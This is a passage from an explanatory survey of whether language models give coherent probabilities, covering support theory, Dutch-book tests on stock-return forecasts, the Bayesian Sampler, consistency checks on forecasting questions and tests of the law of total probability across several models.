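For example, suppose that X, Y and Z each have a support of 1, and that "not X", "not Y" and "not Z" each have 1.5 instead of 2. Then each label gets a probability of 1/2.5 = 0.4 and its negation gets 0.6. Each pair sums to 1, but the three labels sum to 1.2. If replacing "not X" with "Y or Z" raises its support from 1.5 to 1.8, its probability rises from 0.6 to 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64.

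Jev's pairs sum to 1.054, which roughly fits the first prediction, and its partitions sum to 1.14, which clearly fits the second. Qwen's first-token readout fits neither, since its pairs sum to 0.736 and its partitions to 0.71. Both systems contradict the third prediction, since Jev gives "Y or Z" 0.050 less than "not X" and Qwen gives it 0.063 less.

People don't always follow support theory either, so these mismatches don't show that the systems depart from human judgment. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz describe conditions under which people's probabilities for a partition sum to less than one, as Qwen's do, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some pairs of probabilities that sum to less than one and others that sum to more, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

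Naming the alternatives can also make an event seem less likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found this when the named cases were atypical. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found it in several experiments, especially when the details were already easy to call to mind. The test by Li and colleagues was similar in that every question began by defining all three labels, so "Y or Z" added no information. Redden and Frederick argue that a more complicated description makes an event seem less likely because it is harder to process, but this effect may have no counterpart in a language model.

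People's probabilities for a pair of exclusive hypotheses tend to sum to one, but even this may depend on how they give their answers. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (2023) argues that a numerical scale encourages people to divide 100 points between the two hypotheses, which draws their attention to the alternative. Qwen's pairs likewise came much closer to summing to one, on average, when it wrote numbers than when it answered yes or no.

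### Noise as a rival explanation

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts offer a different explanation in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012). They assume that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases and sometimes misread one. If the true share is p and the chance of misreading a case is d, the average estimate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d(1 − 2p).

This pulls every estimate towards one half. The errors on a statement and its negation cancel, so the two estimates sum to one, but the estimates for three exclusive answers sum to 1 + d. This excess can arise without any difference between descriptions. Costello and Watts object that a theory in which memory only raises estimates can't explain why the pairs sum to one, since one estimate must rise while the other falls.

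Jev's partition sum of 1.14 corresponds to a d of 0.14, for which the formula predicts an average of 0.62 for the complement of a label. Jev's average is close to this for "Y or Z" (0.624) but higher for "not X" (0.674). The formula also predicts that no estimate will average below 0.14 or above 0.86, but some of Jev's answers lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Jev's answers barely change between repeats, so any shift towards one half would have to be a stable feature of the model. A constant rate of misreading therefore explains some of Jev's averages but not its individual answers.

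### Categories and the labels inside them

Many applications sort a request into a broad category before choosing a specific label. The probability of a category should equal the sum of the probabilities of its labels. Joy tested whether this holds for Jev and the small open model Laya, using 2,500 examples from three datasets. TREC contains factual questions labeled by the kind of answer they need, while CLINC150 and MASSIVE contain users' requests labeled by intent.

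For each example, Joy asked a system to choose among the categories, among all the labels, and among the labels within each category, assuming that category was right. Multiplying a category's probability by the probability of a label within it gives a second estimate of that label's probability.

One TREC question is how far the service line is from the net in tennis. Jev gave the correct label, "distance", a probability of 0.83 when it chose among all 50 labels. It gave "numeric", the category that contains "distance", only 0.71, although a category can't be less probable than one of its labels. Laya's answers conflicted far more. It gave the category "numeric" 0.97, but when it chose among all the labels, it gave the numeric labels a total of 0.003 and chose "sport".

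Joy measured the mismatch as half the sum of the absolute differences over all categories, which is the share of probability that would have to move between categories to make the two sets agree. The last column gives how often the label with the highest estimate from the two-step method was correct.

| Dataset | System | Average mismatch | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, through categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
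| TREC | Jev | 0.219 | 72.2% | 60.4% |
| TREC | Laya | 0.424 | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| CLINC150 | Jev | 0.349 | 91.0% | 68.1% |
| CLINC150 | Laya | 0.587 | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| MASSIVE | Jev | 0.257 | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| MASSIVE | Laya | 0.689 | 23.8% | 33.0% |

A mismatch means the two methods can't both be right, but a developer can't tell from it which to use. Going through the categories made Jev less accurate on every dataset and Laya more accurate.

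Some applications save time by committing to the most probable category and choosing only among its labels, so a wrong category rules out the right label. Jev and Laya made most of their errors at different steps. On 1,000 requests from CLINC150, Jev chose the wrong category 317 times and the wrong label within the right category 37 times. For Laya on the 500 TREC questions, the corresponding counts were 54 and 279.

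Committing to the more probable category before choosing a label can change the answer, even for a coherent model. In Joy's example, two categories have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and their most probable labels have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.90 within their categories. The most probable label overall is in the second category, with a probability of 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405. The most probable label in the first category has a probability of 0.55 × 0.51 ≈ 0.28.

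Some of the mismatch may reflect unclear category names. For a request for help with paying an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00. When choosing a category, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking" zero, but CLINC150 files bill payments under banking. The category question listed only the names, with no indication of which labels each category contained. Li and colleagues stated the logical relations in every question, which makes their test a cleaner measure of coherence. Joy's results are closer to what happens when a developer connects questions without explaining which labels belong to each category.

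The order of the options also affects the probabilities. When Joy shuffled the full list of labels, Laya's top choice changed in 62% to 77% of comparisons, and about half of its probability moved between labels. Much of Laya's mismatch may therefore be unrelated to categories. For Jev, shuffling moved between 0.06 and 0.17 of the probability, and repeating an identical request moved at most 0.04. Both shifts are smaller than Jev's mismatch on the same dataset.

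### Newer general models

Recent general models do much better on pairs and small partitions. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) repeated an experiment in which Americans estimated Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances in several states before the 2020 election. They ran GPT-5 once for each of the 553 participants, giving it that person's age, gender, education and home state. The sum of the two candidates' chances in a state differed from one by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5.

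However, GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when it gave the second candidate's chance in a state, it still had its answer for the first. It could have subtracted that answer from one to make the two sum to one.

The gap was wider for the four possible results in two states. The sum of people's probabilities differed from one by 1.25 on average, so it was often more than two, while GPT-5's differed by 0.001. GPT-5 gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won, so it was not simply repeating the election results.

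Potash asked each question in a separate session so that the model could not see its other answers. The questions concerned short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a pump with exactly one of three faults. Potash checked whether the probabilities of the possible states summed to one, and whether those of an event and its negation did. The median deviation from one was 0.000 for GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 0.003 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.010 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 0.020 for GLM 5.3.

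The median doesn't show the worst cases, and some sums were further from one. On a harder test in the same study, rescaling Claude Opus 5.5's probabilities for the states to sum to one removed about a quarter of its average inconsistency. Most of Potash's partitions had only two members. Many questions also supplied every number needed to calculate the answer, and a model that calculates each probability correctly will automatically be coherent.

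All seven models reasoned before answering, whereas Li and colleagues switched off Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning and asked it to judge the meaning of a text, which required no calculation. The much smaller misses could therefore be due to the different models, the use of reasoning or the kind of question.

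## Tests on overlapping and combined events

Four exclusive answers give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, of which 14 are worth asking about: the four single answers, six pairs and four triples. The other two are trivial, because the empty combination can't happen and the one with all four answers must.

Only three of the 14 probabilities are free, so the rules impose 11 independent equations. Checking that the probabilities of the four single outcomes sum to one tests just one of these. Suppose a model gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, which sum to one, but gives 0.75 to "the second or the third", where additivity requires 0.70. Checking each event against its negation tests seven more equations, but the model can still pass them all, for instance by giving 0.25 to "the first or the fourth". A tester finds the conflict only by comparing a pair's probability with the sum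 of the probabilities of its two outcomes.

### Fourteen questions about a stock

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published a test that includes all 14 questions. They drew 50 trading dates at random between mid-August and late December 2025, and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. GPT-OSS-120B, the model they used most, came out before the first of these dates, so its training data can't include the outcomes.

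For each stock-day, the prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns with their dates, but not the company's name. Andrews and Sarkar had divided the returns by their standard deviation. The four bins for the next day's return, in standard deviations, were below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. They asked each question in a separate session and requested a probability to four decimal places.

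In one especially incoherent case, the model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return from −1 to 0 and 0.3833 to a return from 0 to 1. These sum to 0.7833, but it assigned 0.8167 to a return from −1 to 1. At these prices, a bettor who buys a third of a unit of each separate bin and sells a third of a unit of the combined event pays 0.2611 and collects 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so whoever takes the other side of these bets is certain to lose 0.011.

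These answers look like counts out of the 60 past returns in the prompt, since 0.4000 is 24/60, 0.3833 is 23/60 and 0.8167 is 49/60. The model seems to have counted the past days in each range and been off by two, because 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. The three numbers don't show which count was wrong.

### Results for 15 models

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average sure loss of 0.0021. Its loss was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on six. These losses are too large to come from rounding, but the errors that caused them are small. A model that got 13 of the 14 counts right and missed the other by one day would have a sure loss of 0.0083, so one such error in every four sets of questions would produce the same average.

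At the other end, Mistral Small 3.2 had an average sure loss of 0.199. A model that gave 0.7 to both an event and its complement would score about the same.

Sure losses differed across models by a factor of almost 100, while average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar could statistically distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by their sure losses, but only 32 by their Brier scores.

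The narrow range of Brier scores makes the models look more alike than they are. Daily returns are so hard to predict that chance accounts for most of the score. If the scaled returns followed a standard normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only the exact frequency of each bin would average about 0.205 over the 14 events. The gap between the best and worst models is 0.019. If the best model's probabilities matched the true frequencies exactly, the worst model's would typically be off by about 0.14, the square root of 0.019.

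More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could inflate the correlation, since memorised outcomes improve both accuracy and coherence. Andrews and Sarkar also used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the ranking compares models as providers serve them and doesn't isolate what makes one model more coherent than another.

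All the other experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which is unusually coherent. The other 14 models might react differently to changes in the questions.

### Joint events

In the two-stock experiment, each prompt listed past returns for stocks A and B. The questions covered the 14 events for each stock and 16 joint events, such as "A falls below −1 and B lands between 0 and 1". For any bin of A, the probabilities of the four joint events that include it must sum to the probability of that bin.

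Adding the second stock raised the sure loss even on questions about only the first. Adding the joint events raised the average loss by 0.0024 over the loss from the two stocks' separate events, an increase larger than the average loss in the basic test.

A similar experiment covered returns on up to four days. It had 52 questions for two days, 122 for three and 248 for four, including questions about joint events such as "up on day one and down on day two". Joint events raised the sure loss here too. Comparing different numbers of days is harder because the prompt's introduction also changed. The model's forecasts for the first day were more coherent when the introduction mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

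Adding events cannot lower the sure loss, so these increases might come simply from asking more questions. Andrews and Sarkar therefore ran a control that always used eight events: A's four bins and four joint events. In a "linked" set, all four joint events involve the same bin of A, so their probabilities must sum to that bin's probability. In a "dispersed" set, each joint event involves a different bin of A.

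For example, suppose the model gives 0.16 to "A falls below −1" and 0.03, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.03 to the four joint events that make it up. The parts sum to 0.18. In a linked set, a bettor can use this gap of 0.02 to split a stake equally across five bets that give the model a sure loss of 0.004. A dispersed set contains only one of the four parts, and because the model gives each part a lower probability than the whole, the bettor finds no conflict there.

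On average, the sure loss was 0.00097 higher for linked sets than for dispersed ones. In a two-day version of the control, the difference was 0.0021. The number of events therefore can't be the only reason joint events raise the loss.

Linked sets let a tester detect more of the incoherence already in the model's answers, without making those answers worse. Over all the combinations in the two-stock control, both designs use the same 16 joint questions, and the model answers each question in its own session, with no indication of which set it belongs to.

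### Changes to the prompt

The next experiments returned to the original 14 events and changed one feature of the prompt at a time.

| Change | Effect on GPT-OSS-120B's average sure loss |
|---|---|
| State how many of the 60 returns fell in each bin | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the returns in each bin, start from those proportions and then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
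| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks, by up to about ten times |

Supplying the counts helped, which is expected if the model sometimes miscounts. The instructions asked for the same counts but then invited the model to adjust them. If it adjusts each event separately, the adjustments can easily conflict. Headlines may cause similar conflicts, since the model decides in 14 separate sessions how much the news should move each probability.

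The irrelevant remarks came as a note from the person requesting the forecast. One mentioned having had coffee that morning, another a phone battery at 70%, and others a mood or a personal investment in the company. The two remarks that raised the sure loss most were that the requester felt optimistic and that the requester had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A forecaster might treat optimism as weak evidence about the stock, but the 14 probabilities should still be consistent with one another.

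A small shift in each answer is enough to increase the sure loss tenfold because the same remark accompanies every question. If each answer moved 5% of the way towards the gut estimate of 0.7, the four bins would sum to 1.09 instead of 1. The sure loss would then be 0.0225, about ten times the average in the basic test. This can't explain the effect of the remark about coffee, which gives no number for the answers to move towards.

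### Asking about the events together

When all 14 questions appeared in one prompt, the remaining sure loss was about as large as rounding would produce. Pairing each event with its complement also helped, but pairing less closely related events hurt. The model seems to need questions with an obvious logical connection, not just several questions at once.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built 30 sets of related questions about future political, economic and technological events. Some sets tested whether probabilities summed to one, others tested monotonicity, and the rest tested whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, more than half the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions within one dialogue, the share fell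 to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These shares count every Dutch book regardless of its size, so they can't be compared with average sure losses.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting shared representation that would keep separate chats consistent. Gemma 2 9B, an older and smaller model, shows the same contrast on questions with known answers. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) asked it for the probabilities of 1,728 dice events and their complements. In separate prompts, each pair's sum differed from 1 by 0.13 on average. The model became more coherent and more accurate when it saw the two events together and could reason before answering.

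### Averaging repeated answers

Andrews and Sarkar also averaged up to five answers to each question before computing the sure loss, and the improvement was modest. Since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times on 95% of the questions, they conclude that randomness isn't the main cause of its incoherence.

That conclusion may be too strong, because averaging removes errors only when they cancel each other. Suppose the model answers correctly four times and miscounts by a day once. Scoring the five sets of answers separately gives one sure loss of 0.0083 and four of zero, for an average of 0.0017. Averaging the answers before scoring reduces the error to a fifth, so the sure loss is also 0.0017.

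Such slips could account for much of the incoherence in the basic test. Answers varied on 5% of the 1,400 questions, or about 70. If those questions were spread at random, about half of the stock-days would contain at least one, which is close to the 48 stock-days on which the sure loss was at least 0.001. The match may be a coincidence. A tester could check by using the most common of the five answers instead of their average, which would discard an isolated slip.

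### Returns years ahead

To include outcomes that nobody can yet know, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's one-day return on the first trading day after the two-, five- or ten-year anniversary of the original date, which falls in 2027, 2030 or 2035. They told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed, so that delisting wouldn't be a fifth possible outcome.

The average sure loss was 0.0080 at two years, 0.0070 at five and 0.0077 at ten. Each is between three and four times the figure for the next day, but the loss doesn't grow steadily with the time horizon. The longer and more complicated question may account for some of the increase.

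### Combining conditional probabilities

Potash tested a rule that links an event to the possible states of a hidden cause. Suppose a newspaper reports on whether a textile plant will close, and its record suggests a 0.258 chance that it is a careful source. If the plant's chance of closing is 0.114 given a careful source and 0.374 given a careless one, then its overall chance must be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

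Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities in separate sessions, then compared each model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one computed from the parts. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and more for the other five models. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of one half. The average gap in log-odds ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

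Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, which separated unstable answers from persistent incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, and Potash couldn't distinguish their persistent part, 0.11, from zero. Gemini's persistent part was 0.28. Averaging over wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gap much more than Gemini's. Potash also found persistent incoherence in Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and much less of it in GPT-6.1 Sol.

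Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third. Individual models were also no more coherent on the wordings of a question that made them reason longer.

### The human-like pattern of 2024

In early 2024, Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 on combined events. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. For each pair of events A and B, such as "cold" and "rainy", they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", "A but not B" and "B but not A".

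They then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero for a coherent forecaster. Two examples are

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) and

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

The second sum tests additivity, since "A" and "B but not A" are exclusive and together make up "A or B".

When people give the probabilities, the average of such a sum is near zero if it adds as many terms as it subtracts, as in the first example. The average is positive if the sum adds one more term than it subtracts, as in the second, and about twice as large if it adds two more. All four language models showed the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

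The pattern alone is weak evidence about its cause. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would produce a similar one. The first example would give 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the second 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The four models also resembled people in how their answers varied when a question was repeated. When people judge the same event several times, their answers vary most for probabilities near one half and least near 0 and 1. The models' answers showed the same pattern over five repeats at a temperature of 1.

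### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu and Griffiths explain both patterns with a theory of human judgment that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, had proposed. On this theory, people estimate a probability by remembering or imagining a few cases, and they draw new cases for each question. Because a small sample can mislead, they also give some weight to a prior expectation, as if they had seen β extra cases in which the event happened and β in which it didn't. If the event happens in S of N imagined cases, the estimate is

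(S + β) / (N + 2β).

Suppose a person at a fair imagines a single throw at a coconut, and it hits the coconut and knocks it off. With β = 1, the estimate for a hit is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3. The estimate for "hit and knocked off" is also 2/3, and the estimate for "hit but not knocked off" is 1/3. These last two estimates sum to 1, which is more than the 2/3 estimated for a hit.

On average, the prior moves an underlying probability p to p + d(1 − 2p), with d = β/(N + 2β). Costello and Watts derived the same formula from misread memories, so averages for events like these can't distinguish between the two theories. In the second example above, the predicted average is exactly d. The theory also predicts that repeated answers vary most when p is near one half, because that is where the number of successes in a random sample varies most.

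Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler for language models because of how these models learn. They draw on another theorem of de Finetti's, about sequences whose order doesn't matter. For such sequences, predicting the next item is equivalent to inferring a hidden quantity from the earlier items and averaging over its possible values. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a model predicting the next word of a reply is in effect inferring the event's probability from the prompt. Word order matters, so the theorem applies only loosely, and they present the link as a conjecture.

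### Can sampling explain answers that don't vary?

GPT-OSS-120B always gave the same answer on 95% of questions, which doesn't fit the idea that each answer comes from a new random sample. If each estimate came from a sample of 60 cases and the event had a probability of 0.4, five estimates would all agree less than once in 10,000 attempts. With no weight on the prior, five answers would regularly agree to four decimal places only if each sample had at least hundreds of millions of cases. The formula allows stable but incoherent answers only if β is also enormous, and then the theory no longer describes judgments from small samples.

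Repeated answers can also be stable in different kinds of tasks. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that a model's ratings of sentences with words such as "only" and "even" hardly changed between repeats at a temperature of 1. Ratings for a subset of the sentences stayed stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. When one response has nearly all the probability, random sampling returns it almost every time.

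Another version of the theory, derived by Zhu and Griffiths, does allow identical answers. In this version, the prompt provides the evidence and the model states its best estimate given that evidence, so the same prompt always leads to the same estimate. The prior could still pull that estimate towards one half. This would explain why the four models of 2024 were already incoherent at a temperature of zero, and why, in the first version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths found that a temperature of 1 made them only slightly less coherent. But this version no longer explains why repeated answers vary most near one half.

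The worked example from the stock test doesn't show such a pull. Adding one imaginary case on each side would have turned 24/60 into 25/62, or 0.4032, but the model answered exactly 0.4000. The theory also predicts that separate parts sum to more than the whole, but here they summed to less. Andrews and Sarkar chose this example because it was especially incoherent, so it may not be typical. The average signed difference between parts and wholes over all 100 stock-days would be a much better test, because the sure loss doesn't show whether the parts summed to too much or too little.

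Potash's results are harder to reconcile with one mechanism shared by all models. For a hidden cause with two states, the Bayesian Sampler predicts that the direct answer exceeds the one computed from the parts by an average of

2d(1 − 2d)(P(X) − m),

where P(X) is the underlying probability of the event and m is the simple average of its two conditional probabilities. The direction of the error depends on the question but not on d, so models with similar underlying probabilities should err in the same direction on the same questions. In one group of questions, the event was a claim that is true only if all its parts are, and the evidence was purely verbal. There, DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answers were too high by 0.19 log-odds on average, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's were too low by 0.32. Potash attributes such differences to each model's own training.

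This doesn't refute the explanation for the 2024 models, whose answers did vary. Those models had to give a number with no other text, and their prompts contained no data about the events, whereas GPT-OSS-120B had 60 returns that it could count.

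## Incoherence as a sign of error

Incoherent probabilities always include at least one wrong number, but that alone doesn't make incoherence a useful warning. The evidence so far suggests, with large exceptions, that it can help people choose between models, because the more coherent model is usually the more accurate. It also suggests that a model's incoherent answers tend to be its worst, and that a coherence test can reveal something even to people who already measure calibration.

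### From chess to forecasts

Software engineers have long tested programs by running them on related inputs and checking that the outputs are related in the expected way. Fluri and colleagues applied this idea to AI systems whose answers nobody can grade.

Their first subject was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning. On 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. They also compared Leela's rating of a position before and after its own recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put Black's chance at 0% after that move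 was played. The move was a blunder that gave White a chance to checkmate.

Leela became more consistent as it became stronger. When it searched eight times as many positions before each rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Only the amount of search changed, so the drop can be attributed to it. Language models differ from one another in many ways, so a link between coherence and accuracy is harder to interpret.

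### Ten checks on forecasts

Paleka and colleagues looked for that link in language models. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. News mostly reports things that happened, so the answer to questions based on it would usually be "yes". To correct for this, the researchers had the model change key details, such as who was involved. All the events came after the models' training data ended and before September 2024, so the researchers knew outcomes that the training data didn't include.

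GPT-4o then combined these questions into sets with known logical relations, for example by using questions A and B to write "A and B" and "A or B". A language model also rated how sensible each combination was, to avoid joining unrelated questions, such as one about SpaceX's value and one about Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Most forecasters answered 500 sets for each of the ten checks, taking every question separately.

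The researchers derived their main measure of incoherence from the logarithmic score. It is the largest improvement in the score, summed over the set, that a trader could guarantee earning by replacing the model's probabilities, whatever happens. By the dominance theorem, this is positive exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. For the bank forecast of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the measure is 0.029, which is the improvement in every outcome from multiplying the odds by 0.744.

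Now take a statement with probability p whose negation has probability n. The negation's probability implies 1 − n for the statement, so the model has in effect given two estimates, p and 1 − n. The trader's best replacement is their average in log-odds, which earns the same amount whether the statement is true or false:

−2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

Probabilities of 0.5 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation get a logarithmic score of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although they also miss a sum of one by 0.1 and have the same sure loss of 0.05. The logarithmic score penalizes the second pair more because 0.01 for the negation implies near certainty that the statement is true, while 0.89 for the statement leaves an 11% chance that it is false.

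A second measure allows for noise by comparing each discrepancy with the random error of an imaginary forecaster who simulates the future many times and counts how often each event happens. The threshold for failing corresponds to a discrepancy that this forecaster, running 400 simulations, would produce by chance about 1% of the time.

### Which checks track accuracy

For each check, the table gives the correlation between forecasters' scores on the trader's measure and their Brier scores. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column gives the result for a useless forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything.

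| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Passes |
| And | p(A and B) is within the limits set by p(A) and p(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
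| Or | p(A or B) is within the limits set by p(A) and p(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Passes |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fails |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
| Double conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Expected evidence | p(A) is the weighted average of p(A given B) and p(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Passes |
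| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 0.5 passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It also passes four others. The three checks it fails, the two conditional checks and "but", have the highest correlations on the news questions. This may explain much of the pattern, because a forecaster who hedges towards 0.5 can look coherent on the other checks without knowing anything. The two conditional checks also have the highest correlations on questions from the forecasting sites, but the "but" check has a low correlation there.

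The correlations come from only 14 forecasters on one set of questions and 12 on the other, and several of these are the same model with a different prompt. With 12 independent forecasters and no real link, a correlation would fall above 0.58 or below −0.58 by chance about one time in 20. The −0.36 correlation for negation is therefore weak evidence that coherent forecasters do worse, but it is a good reason not to rank models by the negation check alone.

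Coherence and accuracy may also go together because better models are better at everything. To examine this, Paleka and colleagues compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, an exam benchmark of college-level questions. The correlation was 0.55 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on news questions. The ten coherence checks together had slightly higher correlations with Brier scores, 0.62 and 0.49, but with so few forecasters the difference could be chance. General ability could also explain the rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on stock returns.

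A model can be more accurate than its rivals and still be incoherent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from the news.

### A forecaster that corrects its own answers

If coherence tracks accuracy, making a model more coherent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, the program writes the related questions for one check and asks the model for all the probabilities. It then replaces them with the trader's coherent set and returns the new answer to the original question. The program can also run on its own output for several rounds.

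One round doesn't guarantee coherence even on the check in use. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program corrects the first answer using the second, which gives about 0.55, but corrects the second using the third, which gives about 0.65. More rounds help, at a price. Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question in the first round, and the cost would rise from about 2 cents to about 2,500 dollars per question by the fourth. The researchers therefore tried only a few checks, all with GPT-4o-mini. These are the results on the news questions:

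| Repair | Violation of the repaired check | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, one round | 0.036 → 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, one round | 0.013 → 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.176 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence, one round | 0.015 → 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.172 |
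| Expected evidence, four rounds | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of the check it targeted, but the effect on accuracy varied. Four rounds of negation repair removed about nine-tenths of the negation violations, but violation of the conditional rule rose from 0.062 to 0.131 and the Brier score got worse. Paraphrase and expected-evidence repair improved the Brier score slightly. In these cases, accuracy tracked the average violation across all ten checks rather than violation of the repaired check. Paleka and colleagues call the runs preliminary and conclude that repair doesn't reliably improve forecasts.

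The worse Brier score after negation repair is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a better total score for the whole set of answers but not a better score for each answer. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the original question, so it worsens the score whenever the model judges the original questions more accurately than their negations.

### Incoherent answers within one model

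Users can't learn which of a model's answers to doubt by comparing it with other models. Potash addressed this in October 2026 by using questions whose correct probability he could calculate, to measure incoherence and error on the same answers. The study was a response to Scientist AI, a design from the AI safety organisation LawZero in which a model can answer either directly or by averaging over possible explanations. If the two methods disagree, the answer depends on which one the system uses.

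Each of Potash's questions involves a hidden fact with two or three exclusive states, such as whether a news source is careful, which of three faults a pump has, which production line a battery came from, or whether one part of a longer claim is true. The model has to infer this fact from a short set of records. Some versions give every number, while others use only words such as "usually". The rule, as in the textile-plant example, is the law of total probability: P(X) must equal the sum, over the hidden states z, of P(z) × P(X given z).

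The gap between the direct answer and the one computed from the parts is measured in log-odds:

gap = logit(direct answer) − logit(computed answer), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

For the textile plant, where the parts gave 0.307, a direct answer of 0.40 would mean a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinitely far away, so Potash first raised every probability below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowered every probability above 0.99 to 0.99.

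Potash asked some questions in three wordings, which makes it possible to distinguish unstable answers from persistent incoherence. Gaps of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 on one question average zero and show instability, while a gap of 0.3 in all three wordings shows persistent incoherence. Each gap is a persistent part μ plus noise with variance σ². Averaging three wordings reduces the noise variance to σ²/3, so the square of the average gap has an expected value of μ² + σ²/3. To estimate the typical size of μ, Potash squares each question's average gap, takes the mean across questions, subtracts a third of the σ² estimated from the spread between wordings, and takes the square root.

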